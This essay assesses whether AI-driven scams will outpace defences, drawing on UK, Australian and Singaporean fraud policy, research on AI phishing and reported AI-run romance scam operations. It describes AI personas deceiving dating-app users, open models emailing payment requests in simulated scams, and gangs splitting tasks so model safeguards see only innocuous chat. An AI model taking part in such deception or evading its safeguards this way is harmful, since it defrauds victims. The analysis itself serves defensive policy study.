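Frontier Economics estimates that losses through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, were about 21 percent (£73 million) lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. But UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that APP losses rose by 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million (Seers, Reuters, 2026). Total payment fraud, which also includes stolen cards and hacked accounts, rose by 4 percent to £1.28 billion, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026).

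Much of the contradiction arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment takes place. Victims of investment scams can take around 18 months to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule.

But to compare like with like, the 21 percent estimate covers only scams that victims reported within six months, so it leaves out much of the investment fraud. Losses in this category, the largest, rose by 40 percent to £221.5 million in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. That is well over a third of all APP losses. AI may also help most with slow scams that build trust through conversation, and the evaluation provides little evidence about them.

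Losses to impersonation scams, such as calls from someone posing as a police officer, fell by 14 percent in the first half of 2025, while losses to romance scams rose by 35 percent (UK Finance, 2025). The trade body attributes the fall partly to education campaigns. If it is right, public warnings may work better against a few familiar stories than staff training does against constantly changing phishing emails.

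The rule applied to every firm at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier Economics compares firms with each other instead. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 percent at most. One would expect this pattern if liability drove the change, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve the next year anyway, and some were catching up on basic controls that other banks already had.

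Some of the fraud also moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Scams using payments abroad and scams using payments to crypto exchanges both grew quickly. Crypto scams were already growing in 2023, so the rule can't explain all of the increase in them.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on how much of this displacement it caused. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and compliance, against the £73 million fall in losses. After adding a likely £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracting the full £39 million rise in scam payments abroad, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is better, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. Nobody can measure how much it would have grown, and any effect of AI would be part of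 that growth.

### Rules in Australia and Singapore

British banks complain that they pay for scams that start elsewhere. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims but are not stopping the fraud, and that the communications regulator should put tougher duties on social media companies. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but their complaint is reasonable, because a platform earns money from selling advertisements for fake investments, while a bank sees only a customer who insists on making a transfer.

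Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, lets the government require whole industries to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, starting with banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, and regulators can impose heavy fines. This puts pressure on the companies that carry a scammer's first message, but a victim may have to show which company failed.

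Reported losses in Australia had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. The government set up the centre in 2023, and banks agreed on their own measures the same year. Losses can therefore fall a long way without a liability law, although the prospect of one may have encouraged companies to act early.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, is much narrower. It covers phishing in which a criminal captures someone's login details through a fake website or app and then uses them to make a payment. The bank bears the whole loss if it neglected a duty, such as sending real-time alerts or delaying risky transactions for 12 hours after someone activates a new login device. If the bank did its part but the phone company failed to block fraudulent text messages, the phone company pays.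 If both did their part, the victim bears the loss.

Police in Singapore reported that scam losses fell by about 13 percent in the first half of 2025. The framework probably explains little of this, because victims made the transfers themselves in most reported scams. It also covers roughly the same kinds of scams that passkeys address, and passkeys could prevent many of them.

### Which defences keep up with cheap messages

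| Defence | Extra work for each additional scam message | Does the victim have to notice? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on text, senders and links | Almost none | No | Chats outside email, hijacked accounts |
| Passkeys | None | No | Payments that the victim makes |
| Staff training | More lessons, at best | Yes | Emails that look relevant to the reader |
| Checks on payments and mule accounts | None until someone tries to pay | Only when the bank asks questions | Payments abroad and in cryptocurrency |
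| Refunds | None until someone loses money | Yes, to make a claim | The criminal usually keeps the money |

If AI lets fraudsters send a hundred times as many messages, message filters must judge all of them, but banks need to check only the few that lead to a payment. Blocking payments also hurts fraudsters far more than cheaper messages help them, as the furniture scam's figures showed. Banks still need staff for some of this work, since persuading a romance scam victim that their new partner doesn't exist can take a long phone call.

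Defenders can use automated conversation too. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes a system in which a language model posed as a victim and replied to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used. About half of the scammers answered. The system obtained details such as mule account numbers at a rate of about 32 percent, or in roughly 400 conversations if that rate refers to the scammers who answered. The operators passed this information to banks.

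This targets a part of the business that remains scarce even when messages are cheap. But a person still had to approve every message, so the system did not yet scale as freely as a scammer's. The study counted only what scammers disclosed, not how many accounts the banks closed or how quickly the gangs replaced them.

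## Does the record of earlier waves carry over to AI?

The argument from precedent depends on its fourth premise, that AI makes social engineering easier in the same way the earlier waves made cyberattacks easier. Researchers who have studied the question disagree, though less than the titles of their essays suggest.

### The case for calm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. In their main example of misuse, a phishing attack, the attacker reads an employee's social media posts, asks a model for a persuasive email and later uses the stolen login. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so limits on the model will either block honest users or miss criminals.

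Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive rather than in the model, though they accept that teaching models to refuse deters casual attackers. They list email filters, browser protections, operating system security and staff training, which defenders developed over decades against human attackers and can now strengthen with AI. But their list suits emails that steal logins, and nothing on it stops people from sending money to someone they have come to trust.

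They are less calm in their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They recall that early internet attacks for a while completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and they think AI might do the same. They point out that an attacker, unlike a company, does not have to reorganise before using a new tool. Their optimism depends on governments investing in better defences across society, which they say the United States has mostly failed to do.

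In their RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl see reason for calm because most cybercriminals are followers who stick with what works, so AI should spread slowly among them. The commentary's evidence is about ransomware, so it applies to scams only by analogy.

Hughes and colleagues described two possible futures and compared them with what they read on the forums. In the more dramatic one, anyone can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that runs itself. In the more modest one, AI saves criminals some work but leaves their business much as it was. The forums looked much more like the modest one. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of protection for criminals' new ideas while they mature, which means most experiments fail and the successful ones spread slowly.

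### The case for alarm

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, build on Herley's explanation of why Nigerian scam emails are implausible. They argue that scammers were limited by the time it took to persuade the people who replied, not by the number of replies. With a language model, one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language. Even the models' tendency to make things up confidently would help a scammer, who must have an answer for every question. Schneier and Raghavan also expected people to run such models on their own computers, beyond the control of any AI company. They conclude that "defense can and will catch up", so they are alarmed about the period before it does.

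Heiding and Lermen are more worried that attackers will get past filters. An attacker can try several models and email versions on a small group, then send the best emails to everyone else. Attackers can also use the same models as the defenders and rewrite an email until it gets through. They want senders to be able to prove their identity, sellers of web domains to check who their buyers are, and AI companies to be liable for losses that better safeguards would have prevented.

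Gressel and colleagues make the strongest claim, writing that several observations point toward the "inevitability of full automation" in romance-baiting. They see several incentives for the gangs to automate: lower costs, more conversations in more languages, less exposure to police raids and better results. But they expect people to keep handling the final stage, when the victim hands over money.

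Together, the calm and alarmed accounts imply that successful raids on scam compounds will speed up automation. Lyne and MacColl say that criminals innovate when an old source of income closes. Gressel and colleagues expect raids to make captive labour less practical, which would leave AI as perhaps the only way to run scams on the present scale. If both are right, closing a compound may not end its scams, though that is no reason to leave trafficked people inside.

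### Whether AI lowers the cost that mattered

Botnets made sending spam almost free, but spammers still struggled to find buyers and banks to process their payments. AI similarly lowers the cost of mass phishing messages, which were already cheap. Conversation scams are different because they took hours of work per victim, and two cases from 2026 show how much of that work a model can take over.

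Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he had four days to make each target fall in love with him. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, according to records he smuggled out. No one could hold that many conversations by typing every message, though only some of those people can have lost money.

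The other case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a network of fake dating apps. *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the figures. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps, and about three quarters of the accounts available for matching were AI personas. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 real users, using about 2.36 million messages from Anthropic's model Claude. Staff stepped in when a user wanted a video call or asked to move to another platform. At a minute per message, writing the messages by hand would have taken about 39,000 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nearly 500 people.

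The studio also avoided two problems that hold back most romance scammers. It owned the apps, so no dating site could delete its fake profiles. Users bought virtual coins to get more matches and messages, so the studio had little need for money mules. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so these cases don't show how common such businesses are.

Most scammers still depend on other companies' platforms. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists three remaining limits on AI-run fraud: the difficulty of producing believable personas, slow replies, and limited access to the means of delivering messages. Hughes and colleagues noticed a marked rise since January 2026 in forum discussion of phone farms (collections of real handsets) and of services that route traffic through home internet connections. Both help fake accounts get past platforms' device checks.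 This suggests that getting and keeping accounts is becoming the harder part of running a scam as conversation gets cheaper.

### One tool that lowers several costs

Each earlier service made a particular step cheap. The table compares them with AI.

| Step | Earlier service that made it cheap | Does AI make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | None of the four | Yes, greatly |
| Reaching targets | Spam botnets | Little |
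| Breaking into a computer or network | Exploit kits, access brokers | Yes, mostly for skilled attackers |
| Persuading victims | None, apart from ransomware negotiators | Yes, greatly |
| Collecting and moving money | Affiliate programmes, cryptocurrency | Little sign of it so far |

In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, published on Schneier on Security, Heiding and two co-authors divide phishing into five phases: finding targets, researching them, writing emails, sending them, and testing and improving the results. They found that language models can automate all five and cut costs by more than 95 percent, but the phases don't include collecting money from victims.

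Ransomware gangs could also buy several steps of an attack cheaply, so AI is not the first change of this kind. But an affiliate had to find, pay and trust a separate specialist for each step, any of whom could cheat or be an informer. A model does the research, writing and conversation for anyone with an account. The resemblance to ransomware weakens the case for optimism, because the damage from ransomware was probably still growing after ten years.

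### AI companies as a new chokepoint

Earlier defences worked best when a few companies controlled something attackers needed and lost money when attacks succeeded. The companies that run the leading AI models could now be in that position. If a gang uses their models to write its messages, these companies can see the gang's side of the conversation even when the messaging app is encrypted, and they can notice one customer running thousands of personas. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, because a company that learns nothing from a single friendly message can learn a lot from 4,700 invented people chatting on dating apps.

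AI companies have used this position. Anthropic reports that it disrupted the operations it describes and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked it from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The gang had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation.

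Gressel and colleagues recommend judging whole conversations, for instance by looking for ones that become intimate unusually fast and then turn to money. AI companies are among the few that could do this. A gang can avoid detection by giving the model only part of the work. According to Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), the researchers expect a person to take over for the final request, so that the model's safeguards have only friendly chat to check.

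An AI company's incentive to stop scams is also weaker than a bank's. Its reputation may suffer if scammers use its model, but it doesn't refund the victims. The liability that Heiding and Lermen propose would strengthen that incentive, but it would be hard to apply when a gang used one company's model for translation, another's for chat and a person for the last step, because a court would have to decide which of them caused the loss.

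### Models that anyone can download

No company can ban a customer who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. For a December 2026 preprint, John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John Gallacher tested 19 models in 190 simulated romance scams. In 21 of them, the AI agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). All 21 used open models, which anyone can download.

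This suggests that safeguards on closed models can work when the criminal step is obvious. In the free-furniture experiment, closed models did collect payments, but nothing in their instructions mentioned a scam. The 11 percent success rate also means that fully automated scams are still unreliable. A gang avoids both problems by leaving the last step to a person.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get. They call access restrictions brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. For persuasion, even a delay of a few months may not help, because older models were already good at winning trust. The AI partner that won more trust than a person in the week-long chat study ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and downloadable models have had well over a year to improve since then.

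Closed models still have advantages for criminals, at least for coding, since the models that forum users ran themselves were slower and worse. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and concludes that policy has to deal with the consequences of misuse, since determined users can switch to open models. A gang banned by an AI company loses some time and convenience but can go elsewhere, so AI companies are more like the registrars that sold web addresses to spammers than the three banks that took the spammers' payments.

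### Whether defenders can keep pace

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence that automation favours defenders comes from software. For years, free tools have been better than unaided experts at finding flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing and could fix what they found.

In a romance scam, the attacker has deeper access to the victim than the defenders do. The scammer reads every reply, while the bank may see only a customer making a payment. Scammers also move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the original dating site or social network can't see the conversation. Defenders can automate checks on accounts and payments, but they can't fix a victim's trust in the scammer the way they would fix a software bug.

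Earlier defences took from three years to more than ten to become widespread, while AI companies release better models every few months. Any defence that needs adjusting for each new model, such as a detector that relies on the style of a message, will always be behind. Passkeys and delays on suspicious payments work regardless of who or what wrote the message, so a better model doesn't make them obsolete. Slow adoption is therefore a problem mainly because so many logins and payments still lack these protections.

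### Earlier defences pushed attackers towards people

Some past successes in protecting machines helped make deception more attractive to attackers. When browsers became much harder to attack, for example, malware distributors went back to deceiving people. AI has now made deception cheaper, so past success in protecting machines isn't evidence that defenders will protect people equally well.

Deceived people still have to log in or approve a payment, and companies control those steps. This is the best argument for optimism, but while British banks were stopping more scam payments, some of the fraud moved to payments that the refund rule doesn't cover.

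The optimist therefore has to show that attackers eventually run out of ways to get paid, as most sellers of pirated software did around 2012. Cryptocurrency is much easier to buy now, so the same pressure on card payments would probably achieve less.

### Persuasion was already cheap, and moving money still costs

There is an equally serious objection to the pessimistic view. Phishing kits and captive workers had already made deception cheap before ChatGPT, but criminals still had to get the stolen money out. If moving money is what limits fraud, making conversation cheaper with AI should change little.

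*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) explains why this bottleneck might last. Fake profiles and scripts get cheaper per unit as an operation grows, but bank accounts, merchant accounts and money mules do not. Each account needs its own identity check, and each mule has to be recruited separately. Their prices may even rise with demand.

A steady price for mule accounts would not by itself stop a gang from growing. Suppose a mule account costs $300 and can receive $3,000 before the bank freezes it. A gang that steals $30,000 needs ten accounts, and one that steals $3 million needs 1,000. The accounts cost a tenth of the stolen money in both cases, so the larger gang still earns 100 times as much. Moving money limits growth only if the gang can't find 1,000 accounts or if competition drives their price close to $3,000. Some forum users already use AI to get fake accounts past identity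 checks, and if that also worked at banks, gangs could move more stolen money.

Cryptocurrency investment scams depend less on mules, because victims often buy the cryptocurrency and send it themselves. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that police catch fewer than 0.05 percent of the perpetrators. These figures don't show how much more money the launderers could handle, but they make a tight limit unlikely. Limits on laundering are therefore a serious problem for the pessimist's argument about phishing that targets bank accounts, but a much smaller one for the argument about long investment scams.

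### A separate verdict for each kind of scam

The precedent holds best for mass phishing. AI weakens filters that judge only the text, but writing phishing emails already took little effort, and thieves still have to turn stolen logins into money. Large email providers have good reason to keep their filters working, and passkeys will protect more people as sites stop accepting passwords. Harm per user will probably stay limited. People with small email providers, or with accounts on sites that still rely on passwords, will be harmed most, as they were by spam.

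Targeted phishing has changed more, because researching a target used to take an hour, which kept most people safe, and now costs a few cents. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar makes a similar point about people who feel safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince. Harm will probably rise for several years as attackers reach employees and savers who were never worth researching. It should then fall where companies have adopted passkeys and confirm changes to payment details by calling a number they already have. These companies control their own logins and payments and bear much of the loss, so they have reason to act. Small firms will probably take longer, as they have with ransomware.

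The record of earlier waves gives little reassurance about long-conversation scams. AI lowers the cost that limited them, and they have no chokepoint as strong as the card networks were for spam. AI companies can see part of the conversation, but gangs can switch to other models. Victims who approve the payments bear most of the loss, and much of the money leaves in cryptocurrency or goes abroad, where refund rules like Britain's don't apply. The shortage of accounts, competition among scammers and growing public suspicion may slow the growth. But harm per user will probably rise until the companies that move the money out have to share the losses.
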